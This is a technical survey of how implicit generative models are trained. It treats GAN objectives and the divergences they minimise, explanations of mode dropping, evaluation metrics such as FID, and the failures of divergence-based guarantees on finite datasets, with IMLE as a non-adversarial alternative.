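# Implicit maximum-likelihood estimation and other non-adversarial ways to train implicit generative models

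## Implicit generative models and how GANs train them

A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer fits to examples and then samples from to produce similar data, such as new photographs of faces. We can specify the distribution by its density, a formula that gives every possible data point its probability weight, or by a procedure that produces samples without stating the density. Diggle and Gratton (1984) called the first kind a prescribed model, defined as a parametric specification of the distribution, and the second an implicit model, defined as a random mechanism that generates the data. A normal distribution with unknown mean and variance is prescribed. An epidemic simulator is usually implicit, because it can generate outbreaks even though nobody can write a usable formula for the probability of a particular one.

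Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan (2016), in *Learning in Implicit Generative Models*, point to climate science, population genetics and ecology as fields where the simulator comes first, because scientists there understand the mechanism better than the distribution it induces. They put neural image generators in the same class. A neural implicit model has a very short description:

1. Draw a noise vector z from a standard normal distribution.
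2. Return x = T(z).

Here T is the generator, a neural network with adjustable weights, and z is the latent code. Sampling takes one pass through the network. The distribution of x is called the push-forward of the noise under T, a term from probability theory that is common in recent papers on these models.

### Why the density is out of reach

Let the noise have density φ and the model have density q. For a simple T, q is easy to find. If z is a single number and T(z) = 2z + 1, only one noise value leads to a given x, and q(x) = φ((x − 1)/2)/2. If T(z) = z², two noise values, √x and −√x, lead to each positive x, and their contributions add up to q(x) = φ(√x)/√x. In general, when noise and data have the same dimension, q(x) is the sum, over every z that T sends to x, of φ(z) divided by the factor by which T stretches volume at z. For a deep network, nobody knows how to list every such z.

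A more general formula differentiates the cumulative distribution function. For data with d coordinates,

q(x) = ∂/∂x₁ ⋯ ∂/∂x_d ∫ φ(z) dz,

where the integral runs over all z for which no coordinate of T(z) exceeds the matching coordinate of x. Li and Malik (2018), in *Implicit Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, give two reasons why numerical evaluation fails as well. The region of integration can break into exponentially many separate pieces, and numerical differentiation is ill-conditioned, so that small errors in the integral become large errors in q. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has d = 196,608, which means 196,608 nested derivatives.

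A worse problem arises when the latent code is shorter than the data, as it often is. A smooth network that turns 100 random numbers into an image can only produce images on a surface of at most 100 dimensions within image space. That surface has zero volume, so the model has no ordinary density on image space.

If T is invertible, however, the sum has only one term, and the density is available as long as T's stretching factor is easy to compute. Li and Malik also count variational autoencoders and autoregressive models (which generate one coordinate at a time, each conditional on those before it) as both prescribed and implicit, because they have an explicitly specified density and a simple sampling procedure.

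### Model, objective and likelihood

The model is T plus its noise distribution. The training objective is the quantity that the weights of T are supposed to minimise, and it can vary separately from the model. Some objectives require the numerical value of q(x) and others don't. People use "GAN" for both the generator and the way of training it, but one can keep the generator, drop the discriminator and train with a different loss. Most of the methods in the coming sections do this.

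"Likelihood-free" belongs to the last of the three. Prangle, in *Likelihood-free timeline*, uses it for inference that rests on repeated simulation from a model instead of likelihood evaluations, and concedes that a more precise name would be welcome. The label describes what goes into the computation. It leaves open what the computation aims at, and a likelihood-free method may perfectly well aim at maximum likelihood, the choice of weights that makes the observed data most probable. Diggle and Gratton did this at the outset: they simulated from the model, smoothed the simulated outcomes into an estimate of the log-likelihood and maximised the estimate. Smoothing of that kind works poorly in high dimensions, so it is no recipe for images. IMLE, which pulls the nearest generated sample towards each data point, is a later attempt at the same goal, and Li and Malik prove it equivalent to maximum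 likelihood under certain conditions. (The "I-MLE" of Niepert, Minervini and Franceschi (2021), in *Implicit MLE*, which *Adaptive Perturbation-Based Gradient Estimation for Discrete Latent Variable Models* (2022) spells "IMLE", is a different method, for estimating gradients through discrete choices.)

Without a likelihood, a model can still be trained by comparing its samples with real ones. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan group the ways of doing this into four: training a classifier to separate the two sets of samples (as GANs do), minimising a divergence, fitting the ratio of the two densities directly, and matching moments such as means.

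### The GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, pair the generator with a discriminator D, a second network whose output D(x) is the estimated probability that x is real. The two networks play

min_T max_D  E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(T(z)))],

with x a random real example and z random noise. The sum is large when D labels both kinds of input correctly, so D climbs it and T descends it.

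Training alternates between updating D and updating T. The computer draws a batch of real examples and a batch of noise, and moves the weights of D a small step up the gradient. After k such steps (Goodfellow and colleagues used k = 1, which takes the least computation), it draws fresh noise and moves the weights of T one step down the gradient of the second term. That gradient reaches T through D, because the derivative of D with respect to a generated image gives the direction in which to change the image to increase D's output. Early on, when generated images are poor, D(T(z)) is close to 0 and log(1 − D(T(z))) is almost flat. The paper therefore recommends training T to maximise log D(T(z)) instead, which keeps the same fixed point and gives much stronger gradients at the start.

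What does the game minimise? Write p for the density of the data. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is D(x) = p(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so at a point where p is 0.3 and q is 0.1 it outputs 0.75. Substituting this D back into the game leaves

−log 4 + 2 JS(p, q),

where JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, defined just below. It is zero only when p = q, so the perfect generator is the unique optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues also prove convergence to it, but on generous terms: D must reach its optimum at every step, and the updates must act on the distribution q itself. Real training adjusts the weights of a network and never runs D to completion. The same paper warns of a "Helvetica scenario", in which T trains too long against a stale D and maps too many latent codes to the same output.

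### Three divergences on a toy case

The Kullback-Leibler divergence from p to q is

KL(p ‖ q) = ∫ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)) dx.

With the data first this is the forward KL, and with the model first, KL(q ‖ p), the reverse KL. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric. It compares each distribution with their even mixture r = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ r) + ½ KL(q ‖ r).

Suppose the real images are half cats and half dogs. One model produces only cats. Another produces cats, dogs and grey blurs in equal shares. Treating each kind of image as a single outcome and using natural logarithms gives these values (the last two rows anticipate the measures in the next subsection):

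| | Only cats | Cats, dogs and blurs |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | infinite | 0.41 |
| Reverse KL | 0.69 | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Precision | 1 | 2/3 |
| Recall | 1/2 | 1 |

Forward KL divergence is infinite for a model that leaves out the dogs in the data and modest for one that adds blurry images. Reverse KL is modest for the first model and infinite for the second. Jensen-Shannon divergence is finite for both and never exceeds log 2, about 0.69.

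The cats-only model is an example of mode dropping, in which a model gives little or no probability to part of the data distribution. Mode collapse is the severe case, in which nearly all the output comes from a few small regions. For example, a generator of handwritten digits might produce almost nothing but 1s. *A Non-Adversarial Approach to Idempotent Generative Modelling* (Al-Jaff, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) defines the two separately, mode dropping by the regions the model fails to cover and mode collapse by the regions where its output concentrates. The next section covers whether the choice of divergence explains why GANs drop modes.

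Forward KL equals E[log p(x)] − E[log q(x)], where both averages are over real data and only the second term depends on the model, q. Minimising forward KL therefore means maximising the average log-density that the model assigns to real examples. When that average is taken over a training set, this is maximum likelihood.

Theorems about GANs usually take p to be the true distribution, but the training algorithm uses only the empirical distribution of the training set. The empirical distribution of 10,000 face photographs puts weight 1/10,000 on each photograph and none on any other image, while the true distribution of faces also gives probability to faces that no one has photographed.

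### FID, precision and recall

Since nobody can compute the density of an implicit model, nobody can score it by the likelihood of held-out data either. Researchers score samples instead. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced the usual measure, the Fréchet inception distance. It feeds real and generated images through Inception, a pretrained image classifier, records a vector of internal features for each image, and compares the mean μ and covariance Σ of the real features with the mean μ′ and covariance Σ′ of the generated ones:

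FID = ‖μ − μ′‖² + trace(Σ + Σ′ − 2(ΣΣ′)^½).

With a single feature, the FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on that feature, and generated images have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the FID is 0.25.

FID compares only the means and covariances of features. A feature that is −1 or +1 with equal probability has the same mean and variance as a standard normal one, so the FID between them is zero even though their distributions are very different. A single number also cannot distinguish poor images from missing ones, so many papers also report precision and recall. Precision is the share of generated images that fall where real images lie, and recall is the share of real images that fall where generated images lie.

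In the cats and dogs example, we can read both off directly. For real images, *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) estimates the two regions from samples. It computes features for 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images and draws a ball around each feature vector that reaches to its third-nearest neighbour in the same set. The union of the balls around real images approximates the region of real images, and the region of generated images is approximated in the same way. Using the third neighbour is a compromise, because both scores rise with the size of the balls.

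Their experiments with StyleGAN, a GAN for faces, show that models with similar FIDs can produce very different images. Two StyleGAN settings had almost the same FID, but one produced good faces with limited variety, while the other produced varied faces of which nearly all were visibly broken. Precision clearly distinguished the two. StyleGAN's least varied setting had high precision and zero recall. With BigGAN, a GAN for ImageNet (a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes), the classes "lemon" and "broccoli" had good FIDs but very low recall, because pictures of lemons vary so little in feature space that missing much of the variation barely worsens FID. FID is also noisy during training. For StyleGAN, it often moved by up to 14% in either direction between consecutive training iterations, so small FID differences between papers deserve some suspicion.

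### Why one pass still matters

Diffusion models and their close relatives, flow models, have replaced GANs as the standard way to generate images. They turn noise into an image over many steps, each a full pass through a large network. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration*, credit them with stable training by regression and broad mode coverage, both of which GANs lack. But sampling is slow. The original diffusion sampler took 1,000 steps. Better solvers need tens of steps, but images from standard samplers degrade with fewer than ten. Large video models can take minutes per clip on data-centre hardware, which rules out live streaming and interactive editing. Phones have tight limits on memory and delay. Each extra pass also uses electricity, which adds up for a service that generates millions of images.

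So there is a good reason to want a generator that samples in one pass, and by late 2026 doing so no longer meant lower quality, at least as measured by FID. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, *CrossFlow* (2026) reaches an FID of 1.62 in one pass, against 2.27 and 2.06 for well-known diffusion and flow models that take 250 steps. Its training loss includes a GAN term, so this result doesn't show that a discriminator is unnecessary. In *Are We Overthinking One-Step Generation?*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence. They first train a network to remove noise from images, then match the distributions of generated and real features directly, without a discriminator. They report an FID of 1.19 in one pass, against 1.88 for a diffusion model with 200 network evaluations, both scored with the same code. In *ROMS-IMLE*, Vashist and Li (2026) get 2.56 with a moderately sized convolutional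 network and a descendant of IMLE.

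## Divergence choice and dropped modes in GANs

A common explanation of mode dropping blames the divergence that GAN training minimises. It has three steps:

1. GAN training minimises a divergence that behaves like reverse KL.
2. Reverse KL stays small when a model misses some of the modes.
3. So GANs drop modes.

*Dual Discriminator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) contains roughly this argument, with Jensen-Shannon as the divergence that resembles reverse KL. If the argument is right, training on a different divergence should fix the problem, and forward KL is the obvious candidate. The claim about the divergence is roughly right for the loss people use in practice, but it explains much less of the mode dropping than it seems to.

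### Which divergence the generator descends

The best discriminator against a fixed generator is D = p/(p + q), and the value of the game is then 2 JS(p, q) − log 4. The formula for D comes from maximising p log D + q log(1 − D) separately at every x by setting the derivative p/D − q/(1 − D) to zero.

Jensen-Shannon divergence treats p and q alike, so this gives no reason to expect reverse-KL behaviour. But hardly anyone trains a generator on this loss. The standard choice is the alternative that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended, minimising −log D(T(z)), which people now call the non-saturating loss. Arjovsky and Bottou (2017), in *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, worked out what this loss minimises. Let q₀ be the current model density and D the best discriminator against it. Then

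−log D = log((1 − D)/D) − log(1 − D) = log(q₀/p) − log(1 − D).

Now average over generated samples and differentiate with respect to the weights of T, holding D fixed. The first term gives the gradient of KL(q ‖ p) and the second gives the gradient of −2 JS(p, q). Each step therefore follows the gradient of

KL(q ‖ p) − 2 JS(p, q).

The subtracted term is at most 2 log 2, about 1.39, while reverse KL is unbounded. Arjovsky and Bottou thought this explained both the good-looking samples and the missing modes. The minus sign bothered them because it seems to push the two distributions apart.

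Shannon, Battenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Non-saturating GAN training as divergence minimization*, removed that worry by collecting terms:

KL(q ‖ p) − 2 JS(p, q) = 2 KL(r ‖ p).

Here r is the even mixture (p + q)/2. The right-hand side is never negative and is zero only when q = p, so it is an ordinary divergence. They call KL(r ‖ p) the softened reverse KL. In their description, the discriminator trains as if for Jensen-Shannon while the generator descends a different divergence. Softened reverse KL penalizes missing data even less than reverse KL does. If the model produces only cats when half of the real images are dogs, and the divergences are rescaled to agree on small errors, the penalty for leaving out the dogs is infinite under forward KL, 0.86 under Jensen-Shannon, 0.69 under reverse KL and 0.52 under softened reverse KL.

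Shannon and colleagues also checked the result by fitting a single Gaussian to a mixture of two. Training with the original loss settled near the minimum of Jensen-Shannon divergence, while training with the non-saturating loss settled near the minimum of softened reverse KL, at a different mean and variance. So Goodfellow and colleagues' remark that both losses have the same fixed point holds only when the generator can match the data exactly.

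Adversarial training can also use other divergences. *f-GAN* (Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka, 2016) showed how to train a generator adversarially on any f-divergence, which has the form E[f(p(x)/q(x))], where x comes from the model and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, and f(u) = −log u gives reverse KL. Researchers can therefore change the divergence while keeping the adversarial training, and test whether the generator still drops modes.

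### Two modes and one Gaussian

Suppose the data come from two equally likely Gaussians, ½N(−3, 1) + ½N(3, 1), where the second number is the variance, and the model is a single Gaussian. It can either spread over both modes or sit on one of them. The Gaussian with the lowest forward KL always matches the mean and variance of the data, which here are 0 and 1 + 9 = 10. The alternative is N(3, 1), which fits the right-hand mode exactly and ignores the other. Numerical integration gives these values:

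| | N(0, 10) | N(3, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.46 | 8.31 |
| Reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| Jensen-Shannon | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| Softened reverse KL | 0.34 | 0.13 |

Forward KL is large for N(3, 1) because half of the data lie around −3, six standard deviations from the model's mean. Reverse KL for the same model is almost exactly log 2, since the data density is half the model density nearly everywhere its samples fall. The wide Gaussian has the opposite fault, with about 25% of its samples between −1 and 1, where only 2% of the data lie.

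Jensen-Shannon divergence is lower for the wide model and softened reverse KL is lower for the narrow one, so the loss in the original theorem and the loss in common use rank the two models in opposite orders. It is fair to say that GANs trained with the non-saturating loss minimise something like reverse KL. However, the usual justification, that Jensen-Shannon itself behaves like reverse KL, fails on this example.

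The example depends on a model that is too simple for the data. For a mixture model with weight w on N(3, 1) and 1 − w on N(−3, 1), the reverse KL is 0.69 at w = 1, 0.37 at w = 0.9 and zero at w = ½, so moving a tenth of the samples to the missing mode nearly halves the divergence. A model that drops a mode has lower reverse KL than one that fills the gap between modes, but a model that covers both modes cleanly has lower reverse KL than either. A neural generator with smooth noise can't split its output into two clusters without leaving some samples in between, but very few fall in the gap if the network's output changes steeply enough from one cluster to the other.

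### Goodfellow's objection

Goodfellow once believed that the divergence explained the character of GAN samples, but argued against this idea in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) for two reasons. First, f-GANs trained towards forward KL still produce sharp samples from a small number of modes. Second, GANs often produce far fewer modes than the generator has the capacity for, whereas reverse KL favours as many modes as the model can represent. Goodfellow therefore attributed the dropped modes to the training procedure.

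The forward-KL evidence is less secure than it looks. Nowozin and colleagues also suggested a non-saturating variant for f-GANs, and Shannon and colleagues later proved that this variant changes the divergence, so that applying it to forward KL gives the gradient of reverse KL. An f-GAN run labeled "forward KL" that used the variant would therefore not test forward KL. The point about capacity doesn't depend on these runs, and the mixture above supports it.

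The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* suggests that the fault in the procedure may lie in the order of optimization. The theorem about Jensen-Shannon divergence concerns min_T max_D, in which the discriminator responds fully to each generator. In max_D min_T, the generator responds fully to a fixed discriminator, and its best response is to send every latent code to the single image that D scores highest. Alternating gradient steps don't clearly implement either order. On a ring of Gaussians in two dimensions, a standard GAN produced one mode at a time and moved to another whenever the discriminator learned to reject the current one.

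Metz and colleagues' "unrolled" GAN supports this diagnosis. It keeps the same game but changes how it is solved, computing the generator's gradient through several future discriminator updates so that each step takes the discriminator's response into account. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, ten or fewer such updates noticeably reduced mode dropping, although a full response would take tens of thousands.

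### Vanishing gradients, missing equilibria and circling

The derivations above assume that both distributions have densities and that D is optimal. The first assumption usually fails for images. A generator with a short latent code produces images on a low-dimensional surface in image space, and real images probably lie close to such a surface too. Arjovsky and Bottou proved that, unless the two surfaces line up in a special way, some discriminator separates them perfectly and is flat around almost every point of both. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is then log 2 and both KL divergences are infinite, however close the surfaces are. The reverse KL that the generator supposedly minimises can therefore stay infinite throughout training.

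A flat discriminator passes no useful gradient to the generator. If D is within ε of the perfect discriminator in both value and slope, the gradient of the original loss is smaller than Mε/(1 − ε), where M measures how strongly the generator's output responds to its weights. Arjovsky and Bottou froze an early convolutional GAN at three stages of training and trained a new discriminator against each frozen generator. The discriminator sometimes reached perfect accuracy in under 50 steps, and the generator's gradient under the original loss shrank by as much as five orders of magnitude within 4,000 steps. With the non-saturating loss, the gradients grew and became noisier, and the resulting updates made the samples worse.

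*Many Paths to Equilibrium* (2017) reports that a non-saturating GAN learned a task on which Jensen-Shannon divergence provides no useful gradient, which looks like evidence against viewing GANs as divergence minimisers. Shannon and colleagues replied that the experiment followed the gradient of softened reverse KL, which remains steep when the distributions are far apart. I think this reply answers the argument, but it still assumes that the distributions have densities. In any case, vanishing gradients can stop a generator from recovering a dropped mode, but they don't explain why the generator dropped it.

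Another possible cause is that the networks may have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither can improve while the other stays fixed. An equilibrium exists if the generator can reproduce the data exactly, because the discriminator can then do no better than a constant output, and the generator cannot improve against a constant discriminator. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, showed that there may be none otherwise. In a one-dimensional version of their example, the data follow N(0, 4) and the generator can produce any Gaussian with variance up to 1, so the closest it can get is N(0, 1). The best discriminator against that model outputs 0.33 at x = 0, 0.69 at x = 2 and 0.94 at x = 3, because the model produces too few values far from 0. If this discriminator stays fixed, the generator can improve by shifting all its output to one side, and the discriminator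 then has to change.

Farnia and Ozdaglar looked for the same behaviour in real GANs. They trained three kinds of GAN on handwritten digits and on faces for 200,000 generator steps, then froze the discriminator and trained the generator for 10,000 more. In all six cases the generator's loss dropped quickly while its images deteriorated badly, so the trained generator and discriminator were evidently not at a Nash equilibrium. The images had been good until the freeze, which shows that a GAN can produce good images without reaching such an equilibrium, and that the lack of one doesn't by itself imply dropped modes.

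Even where an equilibrium exists, gradient steps may fail to reach it. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, reduced the problem to two numbers. Every real example is 0, the generator always outputs θ, and the discriminator gives x the score ψx, with higher scores meaning "more likely real". The generator raises its score by moving θ in the direction of ψ, and the discriminator lowers it by moving ψ in the direction of −θ. With very small steps,

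dθ/dt = cψ and dψ/dt = −cθ,

where c is positive and the same in both equations. The derivative of θ² + ψ² is then 2cθψ − 2cθψ = 0, so the pair circles the solution (0, 0) forever at a constant distance. With finite simultaneous steps it spirals outwards. Near the solution c is ½, and a step size of 0.1 increases the distance by about 0.12% per step.

The generator overshoots the target because the discriminator still has a slope when θ reaches 0. Mescheder and colleagues penalised this slope. Subtracting (γ/2)ψ² from the discriminator's objective adds −γψ to dψ/dt, so the squared distance changes at the rate −2γψ² and the pair spirals inwards. They proved local convergence for the corresponding penalty on full networks, even when the data lie on a lower-dimensional surface. By contrast, neither a standard GAN nor a Wasserstein GAN (which replaces Jensen-Shannon with a transport distance)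 always converges on the two-number example with a fixed number of discriminator steps per generator step. The example has only one mode, so it shows that training can be unstable but not that instability drops modes.

### How samples get stuck on one mode

Sun, Fang and Schwing (2020), in *Towards a Better Global Loss Landscape of GANs*, identified a direct cause of dropped modes. Jensen-Shannon divergence is convex as a function of the model distribution, so if the data contain cats and dogs, a model that produces only cats could lower the divergence steadily by transferring probability from cats to dogs. But a generator can transfer probability only by moving its samples, which must cross the space between cats and dogs.

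Take two real points and two generated points, with the best discriminator for each arrangement. The generator minimises the loss. The paired loss in the last column compares each generated point with a real one:

| Position of the generated points | Classic loss | Paired loss |
|---|---|---|
| Neither on a real point | 0 | 0 |
| One on a real point, the other elsewhere | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Both on the same real point | −0.48 | −0.35 |
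| One on each real point | −0.69 | −0.69 |

When both generated points sit on the same real point, D is 1/3 there, because only one of the three points is real, and 1 at the other real point. The classic loss is (log ⅓ + log 1 + 2 log ⅔)/4 = −0.48. To reach the optimum, one generated point has to move to the other real point, and the loss rises to −0.35 on the way. Gradient descent therefore tends to leave both generated points where they are.

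Sun and colleagues proved that, for n real and n generated points, the classic loss has nⁿ − n! of these traps, one for each way of placing all generated points on real ones with at least one duplicate. For n = 10, that is almost ten billion. The result also covers GANs with hinge and least-squares losses. In all of these GANs, the discriminator scores real and generated points separately.

The paired loss, which Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced under the name "relativistic", is

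min_T max_D E[log s(D(x) − D(T(z)))], with s(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

D is now an unbounded score, and only the difference between a real and a generated score matters. Sun and colleagues proved that, from any arrangement of generated points, some continuous path leads to the optimum without the loss ever rising. They also warned that an algorithm may not find the path. (At the optimum of either loss, the generated points are copies of the training examples, which is a separate problem that comes from finite data.)

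Their experiments suggest that GANs do fall into these traps but can escape them. On data with clusters around 0 and 4, a classic GAN's discriminator loss stayed near 0.48, the magnitude predicted for the collapsed state, and D took values close to 1/3 and 1 at the two clusters. The paired version needed about 800 iterations to escape, roughly a third as many as the classic version. Both escaped sooner with wider networks. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, a convolutional GAN with the paired loss had an FID 15 points lower than the classic version, but the gap fell to about 1 point when Sun and colleagues added spectral normalisation, which limits how steep the discriminator can be.

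### R3GAN

Pairing removes the traps but leaves the circling, because on the two-number example the paired loss equals the classic loss plus a constant. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, therefore combined the paired loss with two slope penalties:

- R1 = (γ/2) E‖∇D(x)‖², over real images
- R2 = (γ/2) E‖∇D(T(z))‖², over generated images.

They proved that gradient descent on the penalised game converges if it starts close enough to a solution and the learning rate is small. The proof assumes that the generator can reproduce the data distribution exactly and that the discriminator can detect any small departure from it. The proof does not establish whether training from random weights ever gets close to a solution.

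Either penalty is enough for local convergence in theory, but training with R1 alone diverged early, with the discriminator's gradient exploding on generated images. Huang and colleagues suggest that early in training, when real and generated images are far apart, a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator elsewhere. Adding R2 made training stable with both the classic and the paired loss, which allowed a controlled comparison of the two.

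They ran it on Stacked MNIST, a dataset of images that each combine three handwritten digits, one per colour channel. This gives 1,000 equally common combinations, and a digit classifier can count how many of them a generator produces. With the same small network and both penalties, the results were:

| Loss | Combinations found | Reverse KL to uniform |
|---|---|---|
| Classic | 693 | 0.927 |
| Paired | 1,000 | 0.078 |

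A model that produced only k combinations, all equally often, would have a reverse KL of log(1000/k). By that measure, the classic GAN is about as uneven as a model that produces only 396 combinations, and the paired GAN is about as uneven as one that produces 925. The final R3GAN, which has a more modern architecture, also produced all 1,000 combinations and lowered the reverse KL to 0.029.

This is good evidence that training against a discriminator need not drop modes. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because pairing changes both the shape of the loss and the divergence that a perfect discriminator would compute. The classic GAN still missed 307 combinations after the penalties had stopped its training from diverging, so unstable training cannot be the whole explanation for dropped modes.

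The evidence is less clear for natural images. Huang and colleagues report a recall of 0.59 on ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, which is higher than an older GAN's but slightly below the roughly 0.63 of many diffusion models. They did not test higher ImageNet resolutions. Large GANs with the classic loss may also drop fewer modes than the theory suggests. Shannon and colleagues plotted the discriminator's outputs for StyleGAN, which uses a non-saturating loss with a slope penalty, and saw no substantial sign of missing modes. However, that test can only reveal gaps that the discriminator has learned to detect.

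Later papers mostly use R3GAN's loss as one component of a larger system. *GAS* (2025) uses it to train faster samplers for diffusion models and describes the paired loss as designed to discourage mode dropping. *AgentGarten* (2026) adds it to the training of a renderer and computes the exact penalties with less computation when most of the discriminator is frozen. *When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series. Its generator also minimises absolute reconstruction error, which on its own favours a single middle value, so the failure is limited evidence about mode coverage.

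*Pairing Regularization for Mitigating Many-to-One Collapse in GANs* (2026) raises a more relevant concern, which is that a generator can reach every mode and still have little variety within each because many latent codes lead to nearly the same output. Stacked MNIST scores do not detect this. A generator that memorised one image for each of the 1,000 combinations and produced them equally often would get a perfect mode count and a reverse KL of zero.

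## What a finite dataset does to the guarantees

The theorems about GANs assume access to the true data distribution p, but training uses only p̂, the empirical distribution of n examples, x₁ to xₙ. An average over random batches is an unbiased estimate of the average under p̂. Li and Malik (2018) point out in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that an unbiased estimate of the average under p would require collecting fresh data throughout training. GAN training therefore compares the model with p̂, which makes the comparison useless for some divergences.

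### Stuck at log 2

Suppose the model q is continuous, so that it gives probability zero to any particular image. Then q gives probability zero to the whole training set, while p̂ gives it probability 1. On the training set, the even mixture r = (p̂ + q)/2 is exactly half of p̂, and everywhere else it is exactly half of q. The ratio inside each logarithm is therefore 2, and

JS(p̂, q) = ½ KL(p̂ ‖ r) + ½ KL(q ‖ r) = ½ log 2 + ½ log 2 = log 2.

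This value, log 2, is the largest the divergence can take, and it doesn't depend on n or q. If the data come from N(3, 1), the perfect model N(3, 1) and the far-off model N(−50, 1) both get log 2, whether there are ten examples or ten million. The optimal discriminator outputs 1 on the n training examples and 0 everywhere else. A model can get a lower value only by putting positive probability on exact training examples, and it reaches the minimum of zero only when it equals p̂.

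Reverse KL fails in a different way, because KL(q ‖ p̂) is finite only if p̂ gives positive probability to everything the model produces. Any continuous model therefore makes it infinite or, in Li and Malik's stricter wording, undefined. The softened reverse KL, which the non-saturating loss follows, has the same problem because half of the mixture r is q.

Adding a little noise to the samples doesn't help much. *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017), which also made the log 2 argument, considers two sets of m points drawn from the same Gaussian, N(0, I/d) in d dimensions. When d is large, two such points are almost always about 1.41 apart, so blurring each point with a little Gaussian noise gives two sets of small clouds that barely overlap. If the noise, relative to the spread of the data, is smaller than a constant divided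 by √(log m), the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the blurred sets almost certainly exceeds log 2 − 1/m, even though both sets came from the same distribution.

### Two meanings of "consistent"

Papers on GANs often describe minimising Jensen-Shannon or reverse KL as asymptotically consistent. Li and Malik noticed that the term has a different meaning in statistics. In the GAN literature, it means that if the objective contains the true distribution p, and the model can reproduce p, then the unique optimum is for the model distribution q to equal p. Every divergence has this property, because a divergence is by definition zero only when its two arguments are equal.

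In statistics, an estimator is consistent if, when the data come from the model with parameter θ, its estimate from the first n examples converges in probability to θ as n grows. Minimising Jensen-Shannon divergence from p̂ does not give a consistent estimator. For the family N(θ, 1), every θ is a minimiser at every n, so more data never narrows the choice. Minimising reverse KL does not give one either, because the divergence is infinite for every continuous model.

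A GAN computes Jensen-Shannon divergence only if its discriminator is unlimited, so these failures don't apply to every GAN. *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (Biau, Sangnier and colleagues, 2018) proves a central limit theorem for the generator's parameters when the discriminator also comes from a parametric family. *An Adversarial Approach to Structural Estimation* (2020) gives conditions for statistical consistency: the true parameter is the unique best fit, sample averages converge uniformly over the model family, and the trained discriminator's loss approaches the ideal discriminator's. *A Convenient Infinite Dimensional Framework for Generative Adversarial Learning* (2020) proves that, with suitable generators and discriminators, the learned distribution converges to the true one in Jensen-Shannon divergence. This doesn't contradict the log 2 argument, which concerns the divergence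 from p̂ rather than from p.

### What survives of forward KL

The forward KL divergence, KL(p̂ ‖ q), is finite only if q gives positive probability to each training example, and a continuous q gives them none. Under the usual convention, forward KL is therefore infinite for every continuous model, which makes it as uninformative as a constant log 2. Li and Malik say forward KL is consistent in both senses because minimising it is maximum likelihood, but this is not strictly true.

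Their Appendix B deals with the problem by changing the definition. It concedes that, as usually defined, neither direction of KL makes sense between a discrete and a continuous distribution. It then sets

KL(P ‖ Q) = E[log p(x)] − E[log q(x)], with x drawn from P,

where p and q are probabilities for a discrete distribution and densities for a continuous one. This agrees with the usual definition when both distributions are of the same kind. For the training set and a continuous model it gives

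−log n − (1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ),

which is finite whenever the model has positive density at every example. The first term doesn't depend on the model, so minimising the whole expression maximises the average log-likelihood. The reverse direction stays undefined, because it needs the logarithm of p̂'s probability at generated images, and p̂ has no such value outside the training set.

The new quantity is no longer a divergence, because it can be negative and it depends on the units of the data. If there are two training examples, at 0 and 1 metre, and the model is uniform between them, its density is 1 at both and the quantity is −log 2 = −0.69. In centimetres, the density is 0.01 and the quantity is 3.91. The quantity also has no minimum for a flexible model. A mixture of n Gaussians, one centred on each example and each with standard deviation s, brings it down to log(s√(2π)) or less, which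 goes to minus infinity as s shrinks to zero.

The average log-likelihood is still a usable objective with a finite dataset. Forward KL from the true distribution depends on the model only through its expected log-density, which an average over n examples estimates by the law of large numbers. Under standard regularity conditions, maximum likelihood is therefore consistent in the statistical sense, as Li and Malik concluded. Jensen-Shannon divergence can't be estimated this way because it contains log(p(x)/(p(x) + q(x))), which requires the density of the data at x, and a list of examples doesn't supply that. Kernel and transport distances, discussed later, also stay finite between p̂ and a continuous model.

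Another obstacle is that generators with short latent codes have no ordinary density on image space. In their IMLE paper, Li and Malik acknowledge that the likelihood is then zero almost everywhere and gives no useful gradient. They argue that IMLE avoids this problem because its loss is a distance, whose gradient grows as an example gets further from its nearest sample.

### The best discriminator on finite samples

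The log 2 argument uses a finite set of real images but the model's full distribution. Sinn and Rawat (2017), in *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training*, made both sides finite, with n real examples xᵢ and n fixed noise vectors zᵢ. The best unlimited discriminator is then

D(x) = (number of xᵢ equal to x) / (number of xᵢ equal to x + number of T(zᵢ) equal to x)

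at the observed points, and anything at all elsewhere. Unless a generated image happens to match a real one exactly, D is 1 on the real images and 0 on the generated ones. A discriminator that is flat around every one of these points is optimal, and it gives the generator no gradient. Arjovsky and Bottou had traced vanishing gradients to distributions on thin surfaces. Sinn and Rawat's explanation is simpler and more general, because any two finite samples from continuous distributions are separable in this way.

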